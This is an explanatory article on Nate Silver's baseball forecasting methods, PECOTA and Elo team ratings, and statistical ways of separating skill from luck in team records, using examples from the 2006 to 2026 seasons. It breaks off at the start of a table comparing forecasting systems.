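# Nate Silver's baseball methods and the idea of a best team

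## The question, the baseball season and Nate Silver's part in it

Nate Silver is an American statistician best known for his election forecasts, but he began with baseball. In 2002 and 2003 he developed PECOTA, a system that forecasts how individual players will perform. He later built a system that rates the current strength of every team in Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional competition in the United States and Canada. Both systems treat a result as partly skill and partly luck, and try to estimate the skill. This complicates what fans mean by "the best team", because the team with the best results may not be the most skilled.

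The 2025 season shows why it can be hard to say which team is best. The Milwaukee Brewers had the best regular-season record in baseball, built over six months, but the Los Angeles Dodgers won the championship. Some experts also favored the Dodgers. When four teams remained, the contributors who voted in MLB.com's *LCS Power Rankings* (2025) put the Dodgers first and the Brewers last. Yet the Dodgers only narrowly won the final, the World Series. *Full 2025 postseason results and final bracket* (2025) shows that it went to extra innings in the seventh game, and that the losing team, the Toronto Blue Jays, outscored the Dodgers 34 to 26 over the series.

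### How the game and the season work

A baseball game has nine innings. In each inning, each team bats until the fielding side has made three outs. A batter who gets round all four bases, on his own hit or with the help of the batters after him, scores a run. The team with more runs wins. If the scores are level after nine innings, the teams play more innings until one of them finishes an inning ahead, as in the third game of the 2025 World Series, which took 18 innings.

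On any given day the player who matters most is usually the starting pitcher, who throws to the opposing batters for the first five or six innings before relief pitchers take over. Pitching is hard on the arm, so a starter needs several days of rest between games. A team therefore rotates about five starters through the season, and its strength varies from day to day. The playoffs have more days off, so a team can rely on its best three or four starters. This was part of the case for the Dodgers in the *LCS Power Rankings*, because their rotation was healthy again and finally in the right order.

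MLB has 30 teams, 15 in the American League and 15 in the National League, and each league has three divisions of five. Every team plays 162 games between spring and the end of September. Each game involves two teams, so a season has 30 × 162 ÷ 2 = 2,430 games, the total that *Postseason Probabilities* (2026), a forecasting site, uses in its simulations. Teams play division rivals more often than other opponents, so two teams with the same record have not faced quite the same opponents.

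Strong baseball teams lose many of their games. Before the 2026 season, the baseball statistics site FanGraphs (2026) projected a record for every team. The best was the Dodgers' 100 wins and 62 losses (62%), and the worst was the Colorado Rockies' 65 wins and 97 losses (40%). Actual records vary more than projected ones because luck helps some teams and hurts others, but a team that wins 60% of its games is very good. In American football or basketball, the same percentage would be only respectable.

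Several things about baseball keep the range narrow. Even an excellent hitter makes an out in about six of every ten trips to the plate. A team typically scores only four or five runs in a game, and a single swing can bring in as many as four. A team that gets three hits in one inning will probably score, but if the same three hits fall in three different innings it may well not, even though its batters hit just as well. A team also cannot give its best hitter extra turns, because nine batters hit in a fixed order. And a weak team with its best pitcher starting may be about as good in that game as a strong team with its fifth-best.

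### How the playoffs work

After the regular season, 12 teams go on to the playoffs, or postseason. MLB adopted this format in 2022, when it enlarged the field from ten teams and replaced a one-game knockout with a short series (*MLB's postseason format, explained*, 2025). Each league sends its three division winners and three "wild cards", the teams with the best records among the rest. CBS Sports (2025) gives the sequence of rounds, and Fox Sports' *2026 MLB Playoff Format* describes the same bracket for the following year. The first team to win four games wins a "best-of-seven" series, and the shorter series work the same way.

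| Round | Teams still in | Length of series | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Card Series | 12 (4 rest, 8 play) | best of 3 | 2 |
| Division Series | 8 | best of 5 | 3 |
| League Championship Series | 4 | best of 7 | 4 |
| World Series | 2 | best of 7 | 4 |

The four teams that skip the first round have a "bye". In each league, byes go to the two division winners with the best records, so a bye doesn't always go to the team with the better record. In 2025 the Seattle Mariners won their division with 90 wins and skipped the first round, while the New York Yankees won 94 games but had to play in it because they finished second in a harder division.

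*The playoff field is set! See the complete bracket* (2025) lists the Brewers first and the Dodgers third among the National League's six playoff teams. The Brewers therefore had a first-round bye and would have needed 11 playoff wins for the title, while the Dodgers had no bye and needed 13. After a regular season of 162 games, a team with a bye plays at most 19 playoff games and a team without one at most 22.

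### Probability, standard deviation and calibration

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or between 0% and 100%, for how likely an event is. If a team has a 60% chance of winning each game against a certain opponent, then over a great many such games it will win about 60 in every 100. Probabilities for single games combine into probabilities for a series. Suppose that this team plays a best-of-three. It wins the first two games with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It can also lose one of the first two and win the third, which can happen in two orders, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The sum is 0.648. Playing three games instead of one has raised the stronger team's chance from 60% to about 65%, and the weaker team still goes through more than a third of the time. (The sum assumes that the 60% stays the same from game to game. With different starting pitchers it would not.)

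Standard deviation measures how spread out a set of numbers is. To calculate it, you find each number's distance from the average, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. In 2025 the five teams of the American League West won 90, 87, 81, 76 and 72 games, according to a hobbyist's simulation page, *2025 Major League Baseball Playoff Odds* (2025). The average is 81.2 wins and the standard deviation is 6.7.

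If a coin toss decided every game, a team's wins over 162 games would average 81, with a standard deviation of about 6.4, and roughly two seasons in three would end with between 75 and 87 wins. The American League West's 6.7 is only slightly more than coin tosses would have produced. Five teams are too few to prove that they were equally good, and the differences were larger elsewhere. In the American League Central, the Cleveland Guardians won 88 games and the Chicago White Sox 60.

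Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It has to be checked over many forecasts, because one result can be very weak evidence about a forecast's quality. In October 2017 the website FiveThirtyEight, which Silver founded, gave the Dodgers a 55% chance of beating the Houston Astros in the World Series (Moreno, 2017, *2017 World Series*). The Astros won, but a 55% forecast can still be good when the favourite loses, since the other team should win 45 times in 100. If a forecaster gives the favourite a 60% chance in each of 100 games, the favourites should win about 60 of them. The standard deviation of that count is about 5, so 57 or 64 wins would be consistent with good calibration, while 45 would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

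A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gave each of the 30 teams a 1-in-30 chance of the title every spring would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one team wins each year. But those forecasts would be useless for telling one team from another. To help with the question of the best team, a model has to be well calibrated and also give different teams different chances.

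### Silver's baseball career

Silver became a baseball fan at six, when the Detroit Tigers, from his home state of Michigan, won the 1984 World Series. Fortune (2023) names his inspiration as Bill James, the writer who, from the late 1970s, did most to popularise the statistical study of baseball. After an economics degree at the University of Chicago, Silver became a consultant at the accounting firm KPMG. He did not enjoy the job, and worked on the side on PECOTA (Player Empirical Comparison and Optimization Test Algorithm), a system that forecasts a player's future from the careers of similar players in the past. It produces a range of likely outcomes, whereas most rival systems gave a single figure.

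In 2003 Silver sold PECOTA to Baseball Prospectus, a publisher of baseball analysis, for a share in the partnership. He left KPMG the next year and for a time lived mainly on online poker winnings. At Baseball Prospectus he wrote a weekly column, "Lies, Damned Lies", and more than 200 articles in all. He also developed his team ratings there, adapting the Elo system from chess, in which a rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. He produced the PECOTA forecasts for every season from 2003 to 2009. In March 2009 he stepped down as managing partner, and other staff took over PECOTA.

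By then Silver was working more on politics than on baseball. He had started FiveThirtyEight in March 2008 as a blog about the presidential election. He licensed it to the New York Times in 2010, and when that contract ran out in 2013, the sports broadcaster ESPN bought the site. It reopened in 2014 with sport, including baseball, as one of its main subjects. FiveThirtyEight published team ratings based on Elo, along with each team's chances of reaching and winning the World Series, and updated them after every game.

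Disney moved FiveThirtyEight to ABC News in 2018. Silver left in 2023, during heavy layoffs at Disney. ABC closed the site on March 5, 2025, and cut off access to its article archive in May 2026.

Silver now publishes a newsletter, Silver Bulletin, and he does not appear to have released a baseball model since he left FiveThirtyEight. At the start of March 2026, Silver Bulletin's *Models and Forecasts* listed presidential approval ratings, pollster ratings, an election forecast, and models for professional football and college basketball. His next big sports model was for soccer. Silver and George (2026) introduced ratings for 211 national teams in *PELE International Football Rankings*, which they describe as a fancy variation on Elo. Joseph George, the newsletter's assistant sports analyst, mentions basketball and football on his website but not baseball. Several readers have asked for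 a baseball model in the comments at Silver Bulletin, and one wrote that baseball had first led them to FiveThirtyEight.

The nearest thing to a successor is Neil Paine's set of Elo ratings and playoff odds for the 2026 baseball season, published in *Updating Models*. Knowledge at Wharton introduces Paine as a former FiveThirtyEight contributor.

### Two questions about the best team

Is there a fact about which team is best? One way to make the question precise is to define a team's strength as its chance of beating an average opponent, given its players, the date and the ballpark. If every team has such a chance, then one team's is the greatest, or a few teams tie, whether or not anybody knows which. Nobody can observe this chance directly. People see wins and runs, which also contain luck, the part of a result that strength does not account for and that nobody should expect to recur. A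 sceptic could reply that the chance exists only in somebody's model, or that "best" simply means having the best record or the trophy.

Even if there is a fact about which team is best, models built to identify it can disagree, as they did a week before the 2025 playoffs. Paine (2025) gave the Brewers the best chance of the title, 20%, and the Dodgers 9%, while FanGraphs favored the Mariners, at 22%. Title odds depend on byes and opponents as well as on strength, which accounts for some of the disagreement but probably not all. In September 2026 FanGraphs gave the Dodgers a 28.6% chance, more than double any other team's, according to MLB.com's *Underselling?* (2026). The Brewers then beat them four games to none and went on to win their first championship, as CBS News' *Milwaukee Brewers beat Tampa Bay Rays in 5 games* (2026) reported. A team with a 28.6% chance fails to win the title 71%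 of the time, so the Dodgers' loss doesn't show that the odds were wrong. They could have been the strongest team in baseball and still have lost those four games.

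## Skill and luck in a win-loss record

The Brewers won 103 games in 2026 and the Dodgers won 100. Comparing the two teams' strength, which baseball writers usually call "true talent", requires knowing how much of a record like that is due to strength and how much to luck.

*Which Great Teams Were Just Lucky?* (2005) separates skill from luck with a thought experiment in which the New York Yankees play a clone of themselves for a whole season. Each team has a strength of .500 against the other, which is how baseball writes 50%. Each should win 81 games on average, but one would typically finish with about 86 wins and the other with about 76, entirely by luck. Real standings combine gaps like this with differences in strength. Nobody can separate the two for a single team, but simple arithmetic can separate them for the league as a whole.

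### Splitting the spread of records

A team's winning percentage is its strength plus its luck. If luck helps strong and weak teams equally often, the two parts are independent and their variances add up (variance is the standard deviation squared):

variance of observed records = variance of strength + variance of luck

The left-hand side comes from the standings, and the luck term follows from the number of games. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, an average team's expected score is 0.5. Every result is 0.5 away from that, so the variance of one game is 0.5² = 0.25. Averaging over a 162-game season divides the variance by 162, which gives 0.00154. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.039, or 6.4 wins. (A .600 team has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per game, so the result is about the same for nearly every team.) Palmer (2017), in *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League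 Baseball*, checked this by simulating 1,000 seasons in which a coin flip decided every game, and got 6.35 wins.

Actual records vary more than luck alone would produce. FanGraphs' *The State of League Parity* (2023) puts the standard deviation of winning percentage at about .090 in 2021 and 2022, which is 14.6 wins over a full season. In the final 2025 standings, the standard deviation was 11.5 wins, a variance of 132. Subtracting the 40.5 due to luck leaves a variance of about 92 for team strength, or a standard deviation of 9.6 wins.

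| Season | Standard deviation of wins | Standard deviation of strength, in wins | Luck's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | 14.6 | 13.1 | 19% |
| 2023 | 12.9 | 11.2 | 24% |
| 2024 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 27% |
| 2025 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 31% |
| 2026 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 35% |

Teams' records seem to have drawn closer together, but with only 30 teams, the spread in any one season is uncertain by about a win and a half. A single terrible team can also widen it a lot. In 2025, for example, the Rockies' 43 wins account for more than a third of the variance.

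Palmer estimates that the standard deviation of team strength was about 13 wins in the first half of the twentieth century and has been about 9 since 1971. He describes skill and luck as almost equal over a modern season, which slightly overstates the role of luck. His own standard deviations for 2011 to 2016 are 8.9 wins for skill and 6.4 for luck, so luck accounts for about a third of the variance.

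Nahinsky (2020), in *Luck, Skill, and Head-to-Head Competition in Major League Baseball*, gives skill more weight than Palmer does. He finds that skill outweighed luck by at least 1.7 to 1 in every decade since 1900, and attributes much of the apparent decline in skill's share to the divisional schedule that began in 1969. But for the years since then he used only games within divisions and scaled them up to 162, which enlarges luck too. If a team plays 72 division games, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 4.2 wins, which becomes 9.5 after scaling. Nahinsky subtracts only the 6.4 that belongs to a real 162-game season, so his method counts the rest as skill. He acknowledges that his correction may be too large, and Palmer's split looks closer to the truth.

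### Regression to the mean

Suppose that a team wins 15 of its first 25 games. Its record is .600, but most teams that start this well don't keep it up. FanGraphs' *Elo vs. Regression to the Mean* gives the usual remedy, which is to add 70 imaginary games of .500 ball, 35 wins and 35 losses, to the team's record:

(15 + 35) ÷ (25 + 70) = .526

A team at 60–40 has the same .600 record over four times as many games, and the same sum gives (60 + 35) ÷ (100 + 70) = .559. At those rates the first team would end the season with about 87 wins and the second with about 95. This is regression to the mean: moving an observed record towards the league average in order to estimate strength. (Elo ratings get to a similar estimate by another route.)

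The number 70 comes from the variance split. After n games, luck has a variance of 0.25/n. The best estimate gives the observed record a weight equal to strength's share of the total variance, and gives the league average the rest. If V is the variance of strength, the weight is

V ÷ (V + 0.25/n) = n ÷ (n + 0.25/V)

which is exactly what adding 0.25/V games of .500 ball does. If strength has a standard deviation of .060, or 9.7 wins, then V is 0.0036 and 0.25/V is 69. FanGraphs' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* puts the same point another way: the constant is the number of observations at which a sample's reliability reaches one half. For a baseball team that comes around the middle of June. Until then a team's distance from .500 is, on average, more luck than strength.

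So the constant depends on how unequal the teams are. The spread in 2021 and 2022 implies a constant of only 38 games, compared with 71 for 2025 and 85 for 2026. Palmer's figure of 9 wins implies 81. The American League of 2015 was an extreme case, with a standard deviation in win totals of 7.2, the lowest since MLB grew to 30 teams, according to ABC13's *Why the American League standings look so ... weird* (2026). Coin flips would have given 6.4. Taken literally, those numbers imply a constant of almost 600 games, which would make even a full season's record in that league mostly luck. In ordinary years the choice of constant matters less. The 60–40 team comes out at .572 with a constant of 38 and at .554 with 85, a difference of about three wins over a season.

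Palmer also compared his simulation with how real teams did the next year. In the simulation, where team strength had a standard deviation of 9 wins, teams that won 89 to 91 games had an average strength of 86.5 wins. The 177 real teams that won 89 to 91 games from 1901 on averaged 86.6 wins the following season. He concludes that regression to the mean is simply due to luck, but the match is partly a coincidence. In his own table, the standard deviation of strength over that whole period is about 11 wins, and at that level luck alone would bring a 90-win team back only to about 88. Some of the drop probably came from real changes in the teams, since players age, get hurt and leave.

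### How sure the estimate is

Regression to the mean is a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a "prior", a statement of how likely each value was before the evidence, and revises it using the evidence. A contributor to Clutch Hits' *Tango's 11 points to think about* (2004) describes the full method for batters, which is to list how common each level of true talent is in the league and work out how well each level fits the player's results. For teams, the prior is a bell curve centred on .500 with a standard deviation of .060. If a beta distribution with both parameters at 35 is used for that curve, the full calculation reduces to adding 35 wins and 35 losses to the team's record.

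The Bayesian estimate also has a margin of error. After n games, its standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 ÷ (n + 70). For the 15–10 team that is .051, so the team's strength has about a two-in-three chance of lying between .475 and .577, and the team may well be below average. For the 60–40 team the margin is .038, and after 162 games it is still .033, or 5.3 wins. The estimate for the 2026 Brewers, who won 103 games, is 96 wins, plus or minus about five.

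This prior ignores what was known about each team before the season. If the Dodgers and the Rockies had both started 2026 at 15–10, the estimate for each would have been .526, although FanGraphs' spring projections had the Dodgers first and the Rockies last. A better estimate pulls each team's record towards its own projection, and pulls it more strongly, because teams' strengths lie closer to a good projection than to .500.

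### The Pythagorean record

Wins throw away information. A 10–1 win and a 2–1 win count the same, though the first is better evidence of a strong team. In the early 1980s Bill James proposed estimating a team's winning percentage from its runs alone:

runs scored² ÷ (runs scored² + runs allowed²)

The squares in the formula reminded people of Pythagoras' theorem, so the win-loss record that a team's runs would normally produce became known as its Pythagorean record. Marchi's *The Relation Between Runs and Wins* applies the formula to the 2011 Boston Red Sox, who scored 875 runs and allowed 737. It gives .585, or 95 wins. The Red Sox won 90 and missed the playoffs on the last night of the season. They won by an average of 4.3 runs and lost by an average of 3.5, so they scored many of their runs in games they would have won without them.

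Later analysts adjusted the exponent. Marchi finds that 1.82 fits the seasons since 2001 best, and Cleary, Jeffries and colleagues, in *Extending James' Pythagorean Formula for Head-to-Head Matchups*, give 1.87 and 1.83 as the values in common use. They also report that the formula can be derived by assuming that a team's runs scored and runs allowed follow Weibull distributions, a family of bell-like curves. In Clay Davenport and Keith Woolner's version, called Pythagenport, the exponent varies with the number of runs in a typical game. These refinements improve accuracy only slightly. In Bleacher Report's *Measuring the Accuracy of Baseball's Win-Percentage Estimators*, which compares estimates for teams since 1921, the typical error was 4.10 wins with an exponent of 2, 4.02 with 1.83 and 3.99 with Pythagenport. For teams near the average, all of these versions agree with an old rule of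 thumb that ten extra runs are worth one extra win.

If the Pythagorean formula's error of about 4 wins is all luck in how a team's runs fell across its games, that luck has a variance of 16, out of a total variance for luck of 40.5. This leaves about 24 for luck in the runs themselves, a standard deviation of about 5 wins instead of 6.4. The Pythagorean record would then be a more accurate measure of strength than the actual record, and one would regress it by adding about 42 games instead of 70, but it could still be far from the team's true strength.

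### From runs to hits and walks

A team's run total also depends partly on luck, because it matters whether the team's hits happen to fall in the same inning. Davenport (2006) adjusts for this luck in *Final Adjusted Standings for 2006*. His "first-order" wins are the Pythagorean record (in the Pythagenport version). His "second-order" wins replace the actual runs scored by the team and its opponents with the runs that their hits, walks and other batting events would normally produce. "Third-order" wins also adjust for the quality of the pitching and hitting that the team faced.

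The steps can make a team look much better or worse, as these five from 2006 show. The last column shows how each team did the next year.

| Team | Wins in 2006 | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Wins in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Indians | 78 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 96 |
| Oakland Athletics | 93 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 76 |
| New York Mets | 97 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 88 |
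| Chicago White Sox | 90 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 72 |
| Chicago Cubs | 66 | 69.3 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 85 |

The method seems to have worked well for Cleveland and Oakland. In 2006 Cleveland finished 15 games behind Oakland, though it had the stronger team by Davenport's figures, and the next year it finished 20 games ahead. The White Sox and Cubs show the method's limits, since nothing in their 2006 statistics pointed to the White Sox's 18-game fall or the Cubs' 19-game rise the next year.

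### Do runs predict better than wins?

Testing all 30 teams in Davenport's table is fairer than testing five. The table below compares each of his 2006 measures with actual wins in 2007. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the 2006 figure and 2007 wins.

| Measure in 2006 | Correlation with 2007 wins | Typical error, in wins |
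|---|---|---|
| Actual wins | 0.48 | 9.7 |
| First-order wins | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| Second-order wins | 0.59 | 8.0 |
| Third-order wins | 0.58 | 8.0 |

Runs predicted the next season's wins better than wins did, and hits and walks did slightly better than runs. Adjusting for opponents didn't help. Forecasting 81 wins for every team would have had a typical error of 9.1 wins, which is smaller than the error from using the unregressed 2006 record. With 30 teams, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.15, so one pair of seasons is too little to rank the measures reliably. Roster changes over the winter also make the next season harder to predict with any measure.

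The two most recent seasons support the formula less. RotoWire's *The Unluckiest MLB Teams of 2025* (2025) reports how far several teams finished from their Pythagorean records. For seven of them (the Rangers, Rays, Braves, Diamondbacks, Guardians, Blue Jays and Marlins), the 2025 record and the Pythagorean record each missed 2026 wins by about nine on average. The formula correctly predicted that the Rays and Braves would improve and the Blue Jays would decline. It also predicted improvement for the Rangers, whose runs scored and allowed in 2025 implied 90 wins, but they won 81 games that year and 80 the next.

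Cleary and colleagues tested a version of the formula on playoff games. They used both teams' runs to estimate the higher seed's chance of winning each series, and compared this with a method that uses only the two winning percentages. The higher seed won 80 of 149 series from 2001 to 2019. The run-based chances added up to 80.2 and the record-based ones to 83.2. Cleary and colleagues call the agreement phenomenal, but chance alone moves a count like this by about six series either way, so the result is consistent with both methods. A total can also be accurate when the individual forecasts are poor.

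All this evidence modestly favours runs over wins. The argument from variance supports the same conclusion and is probably better, since it doesn't depend on which pair of seasons one picks.

### Close games

Most of the gap between a team's actual and Pythagorean records comes from close games. A team that wins by one run and loses by six will win more games than the formula predicts. Marchi finds this pattern in 2011, when the San Francisco Giants won many one-run games and finished well above their Pythagorean record, while the San Diego Padres won few and finished below theirs. Whether winning close games is a skill remains in dispute.

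Records in one-run games mostly look like coin flips. In 2025, according to RotoWire, the Rangers went 21–29 in those games, the Rays 22–29 and the Braves 21–35. The number of heads in 50 coin tosses has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the Rangers and Rays were about one standard deviation below an even record and the Braves not quite two. Among 30 teams, one or two should do as badly as the Braves by luck alone.

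The 2021 Seattle Mariners allowed 51 more runs than they scored and still won 90 games, 14 more than a simple run-difference formula gives. That is the most extreme miss among the 660 team-seasons in Marchi's data, and chance alone should produce one about that large in a sample of that size. Seasons like this lead people to believe in a gift for winning close games, but they need not be evidence of one. Across the whole sample, 68% of teams finished within one standard deviation of the formula and 95% within two, as expected from a bell curve.

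A bell curve doesn't prove that only luck is involved, because it could include small differences in skill. The most plausible such skill is relief pitching. A manager can save his best relievers for narrow leads and use the worst ones when the game is already lost. The runs those weak relievers allow lower the team's Pythagorean record but not its actual record. A team that does this well has a better chance of beating an average opponent than its runs imply. That counts as skill under the definition of strength, but the formula leaves it out.

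Marchi measures how much a top closer, the reliever who finishes games when his team is narrowly ahead, helps a team beat its Pythagorean record. Teams with a pitcher who finished more than 50 games and allowed fewer than 2.5 earned runs per nine innings beat that record by an average of 0.82 wins. Even that may be too high, because a closer gets to finish 50 games partly because his team keeps handing him small leads, so the sample leans towards teams that won many close games for whatever reason. A great closer also doesn't guarantee a winning record in close games. The 2025 Red Sox had a dominant one in Aroldis Chapman, and their relievers had the second-best earned run average of any team's, but they blew 28 saves and did not have a winning record in one-run games.

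### Teams that keep beating expectations

A team that beat the Pythagorean formula year after year would be stronger evidence of skill than any single season. Doolittle (2026), in *Why the Brewers, Guardians keep defying expectations*, calls Milwaukee and Cleveland "perennial overachievers", and the Brewers won the World Series four months later. But a team can defy people's expectations without beating the formula. The Brewers' 97 wins in 2025 were about what their runs warranted, and RotoWire's luck ranking, an average of three published measures, puts them 17th unluckiest of 30 teams. If people underrated the Brewers, they misjudged the players, and the Pythagorean record would have corrected that mistake.

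The Cleveland Guardians won 88 games in 2025 while allowing more runs than they scored, and their Pythagorean record was 80–82. Only four other teams in 25 years had reached the playoffs with a negative run difference in a full season. Cleveland won 85 games in 2026, five more than one would expect of an 80-win team, but that difference is within ordinary luck.

It would take many seasons to establish that a club has a knack for winning more games than the formula predicts. The formula's typical error is about 4 wins a season, and the error in an average over several seasons shrinks with the square root of their number. Suppose that a club has a knack worth two wins a year. After four seasons its average surplus would still be uncertain by about two wins, and the surplus would not reach twice its typical error until 16 seasons had passed. By then hardly anyone who had the knack would still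 be with the club.

Some apparent luck is really a change in a team's strength. With 60 games left in 2025, the Rays were four games above .500 and had outscored their opponents by 66 runs. They then lost eight of nine, traded away some of their players, and went 24–36 over those 60 games. RotoWire ranks them the season's second-unluckiest team, seven wins short of their Pythagorean record, but that record combines results from before the trades with those of the weaker team afterward. Bad luck in one-run games explains some of the missing wins. For the rest of the season, however, the Rays' remaining roster was a better guide to their strength than their Pythagorean record.

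## Forecasting players: how PECOTA works and how well it did

PECOTA forecasts each player, and the forecasts for a whole roster add up to an estimate of the team's strength before the season begins. The team's record from the previous season, by contrast, reflects some players who have since left. Silver chose the acronym to match the surname of Bill Pecota, a light-hitting infielder of the 1980s and 1990s who played every position on the field.

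### Careers instead of an average curve

PECOTA combines two older ideas. One is similarity scores, which Bill James devised in the 1980s to measure how alike two players' careers were. A pair starts with 1,000 points and loses some for every difference in their statistics. James's readers used the scores mostly for arguments about the past. For instance, if the players most similar to a retired outfielder are all in the Hall of Fame, he has a good claim to be there too. According to Baseball-Reference's *Similarity scores*, forecasters later used the idea to predict players' futures, reasoning that similar players tend to have similar careers.

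Silver's other source was Vlad, an earlier forecasting system at Baseball Prospectus. Its author, Gary Huckabay, assigned each player to one of about 15 career paths. In PECOTA, every player in the database supplies a path instead, and the similarity scores determine which paths count for a given player.

Silver wanted separate paths because an average path may not fit any individual player well. Silver (2004) illustrates this with four invented careers, including a hitter who peaks at 24 and another who is still improving at 30. Their average is a smooth curve that rises until 26 or 27 and then falls, which describes none of the four well. Many forecasting systems applied a curve like that to everyone, for example by lowering every hitter's projected performance by 3% between the ages of 29 and 30. If slow third basemen who draw a lot of walks age differently from fast outfielders, a forecaster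 should do better by looking at how earlier players of the same type aged.

### A forecast step by step

PECOTA begins with a baseline, an estimate of how good the player is now. According to a 2012 summary at Baseball Prospectus, the system takes a weighted average of past seasons, with recent ones counting for more, and then regresses that average toward the mean. In Silver's time, PECOTA used the last three seasons and adjusted them for the player's ballparks and league. For minor leaguers, Clay Davenport's formulas translated their statistics into what they would probably have done in the majors.

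The regression matters because a single season contains a lot of luck. Silver simulated ten seasons of 500 at-bats for a hitter with a 1-in-20 chance of a home run in each at-bat. The hitter should average 25 home runs a season, but his totals ranged from 18 to 33. Other statistics can reveal some of this luck. A hitter with 33 home runs but only 16 doubles was probably lucky, since both come from hitting the ball hard. For pitchers, Silver found that strikeout and walk rates predict future earned run average (ERA, the runs charged to a pitcher per nine innings) better than past ERA does.

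PECOTA next searches for comparable players. By about 2007 the database held about 20,000 seasons by major-league hitters since the Second World War and about 15,000 translated minor-league seasons. PECOTA scores how similar the player is to them in production (batting average, power, walks), usage (how much he has played), body (height, weight, handedness) and fielding position. It compares three-year windows at the same age, so a pitcher's seasons from ages 35 to 37 are compared with other pitchers' seasons at those ages. Silver used past data to estimate how much each attribute should count, and kept the weights secret.

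The results are easy to read even though the weights are not public. In *Chat*, a question-and-answer session, Silver (2005) listed Ron Santo, Gary Sheffield, Dwight Evans and Adrian Beltre among the ten closest matches for David Wright, the New York Mets' 22-year-old third baseman. Mike Schmidt, perhaps the greatest third baseman of all, could not be on the list because he had not reached the majors at 21 and the minor-league data did not go back far enough. When close matches are scarce, the program accepts less similar players. Julio Franco, who was still playing at 46, had no matches, so Silver extended a standard ageing curve by a year.

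What the comparable players did next then becomes the player's ageing path. Silver never published the formula, but its general form is

forecast = baseline + (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where c is how much a comparable player improved or declined in the following season and w is his weight, which is larger the closer the match. Suppose that a hitter has a baseline of .270 and three comparables, with weights 3, 2 and 1, who changed by +.020, +.005 and −.015. The weighted average change is +.009, so the forecast is .279. In practice PECOTA used as many as 100 comparables.

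The same method can forecast several years ahead. In April 2003 Silver's five-year forecast at Baseball Prospectus for the 23-year-old Albert Pujols was 6.8, 6.9, 6.5, 5.8 and 5.6 wins above replacement, the wins he would add compared with a readily available substitute. The forecast falls just as Pujols reaches the age at which hitters usually peak, presumably because some young stars like him got hurt or declined, and their lost seasons pull the average down.

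PECOTA uses the spread of results among comparable players to give a range of forecasts. A player should exceed his 90th-percentile forecast one time in ten and fall short of his 10th-percentile forecast one time in ten. A "weighted mean" summarises the whole range. In 2005 Pujols's weighted mean was 39 home runs, which disappointed some readers. Silver explained that it was an average of many possible seasons, some with 54 home runs and some with 12 after a long injury. Because these forecasts are averages, the highest one in the league is nearly always lower than the total that ends up leading it.

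### One player: Wily Mo Pena

Wily Mo Pena was a large young outfielder with the Cincinnati Reds who struck out very often and had done little in the majors. PECOTA's forecast for his 2004 season was so favourable that Silver and his colleagues joked about it and told readers not to trust it. In August, with Pena hitting well, Silver went through the reasons in an article for Baseball Prospectus.

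The main one was power at a young age. Isolated power is slugging percentage minus batting average, which leaves only the extra bases from doubles, triples and home runs. These are Pena's figures after translation to major-league terms:

| Season | Level | Age | At-bats | Isolated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Class A | 19 | 511 | .179 |
| 2002 | Double-A | 20 | 388 | .147 |
| 2003 | Triple-A and majors | 21 | 216 | .173 |
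| Major-league average | | | | .170 |

At 21, Pena already had average major-league power. Hitters with that much power at that age usually gain a lot more by 24 or 25, whereas those who start with almost none seldom develop it. Pena's size also helped his forecast, because big players' power had developed better in the past. His strikeouts helped too, which surprised Silver. Between two otherwise equal hitters, the one who struck out more went on to hit more home runs, but for a lower batting average. The Reds' new ballpark also suited Pena, because it seemed to favour power over batting average. Detroit's park had the opposite effect, and his forecast there would have been about eight points lower in Equivalent Average. This statistic measures all-round hitting on the scale of batting average, with .260 as the norm.

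Pena's Equivalent Average in August was .285, which matched his 60th-percentile forecast. He finished the year with 26 home runs, and in 2005 Baseball Prospectus counted the forecast among the system's big successes and published another favourable one. The one-year forecast was good, but he never hit 26 again and was out of the majors by 27, so the longer-term optimism was misplaced. One player's results are weak evidence either way, especially when Silver chose to write about him because the forecast had worked.

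### Would a simple average do as well?

The analyst Tom Tango, posting as TangoTiger, replied to Silver's 2004 essay the next day in an online discussion, *Silver* (2004). He and others doubted that using comparable players improved forecasts much over a far simpler method. Tango had built such a method and named it Marcel, after a monkey, because it used as little intelligence as possible. Baseball-Reference's *Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System* quotes him calling it the "minimum level of competence that you should expect from any forecaster."

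Marcel weights a hitter's last three seasons 5, 4 and 3, starting with the most recent. It then adds 1,200 plate appearances of league-average hitting to regress the result toward the mean. Finally, it raises the result by 0.6% for each year the player is under 29, or lowers it by 0.3% for each year over. It does not use height, position or comparable players.

Bill Pecota can serve as a test case. In 1991, at 31, he had his best season, with an OPS of .756. (OPS is on-base percentage plus slugging percentage, a measure of hitting.) It had been .719 the year before and .684 the year before that, in much less playing time. The weighted average of the three seasons is .739, and adjusting for regression and age gives a forecast of about .73. In 2011 Baseball Prospectus ran a simplified PECOTA on the same seasons and got .716. Pecota's actual OPS in 1992 was .590. PECOTA was closer, but the two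 forecasts were only about .014 apart and both were more than .12 too high.

Larger comparisons come out much the same way. Silver tested PECOTA against six rival systems on the 2003 season for Baseball Prospectus. PECOTA came first overall, mostly because of its pitching forecasts. For pitchers with at least 50 innings, its typical error in ERA was 1.11 runs, compared with 1.14 to 1.24 for the rivals. For hitters with at least 300 plate appearances, Ken Warren's free forecasts were the best. Marcel was not in the test, but Silver conceded that a naive weighted average gets a forecaster 90% of the way.

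In 2010 Colin Wyers, who had taken over work on PECOTA, included Marcel and Sean Smith's CHONE system in a test for Baseball Prospectus. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily, calculated after adjusting for that year's low scoring.

| System | Error in hitters' OPS | Error in pitchers' ERA |
|---|---|---|
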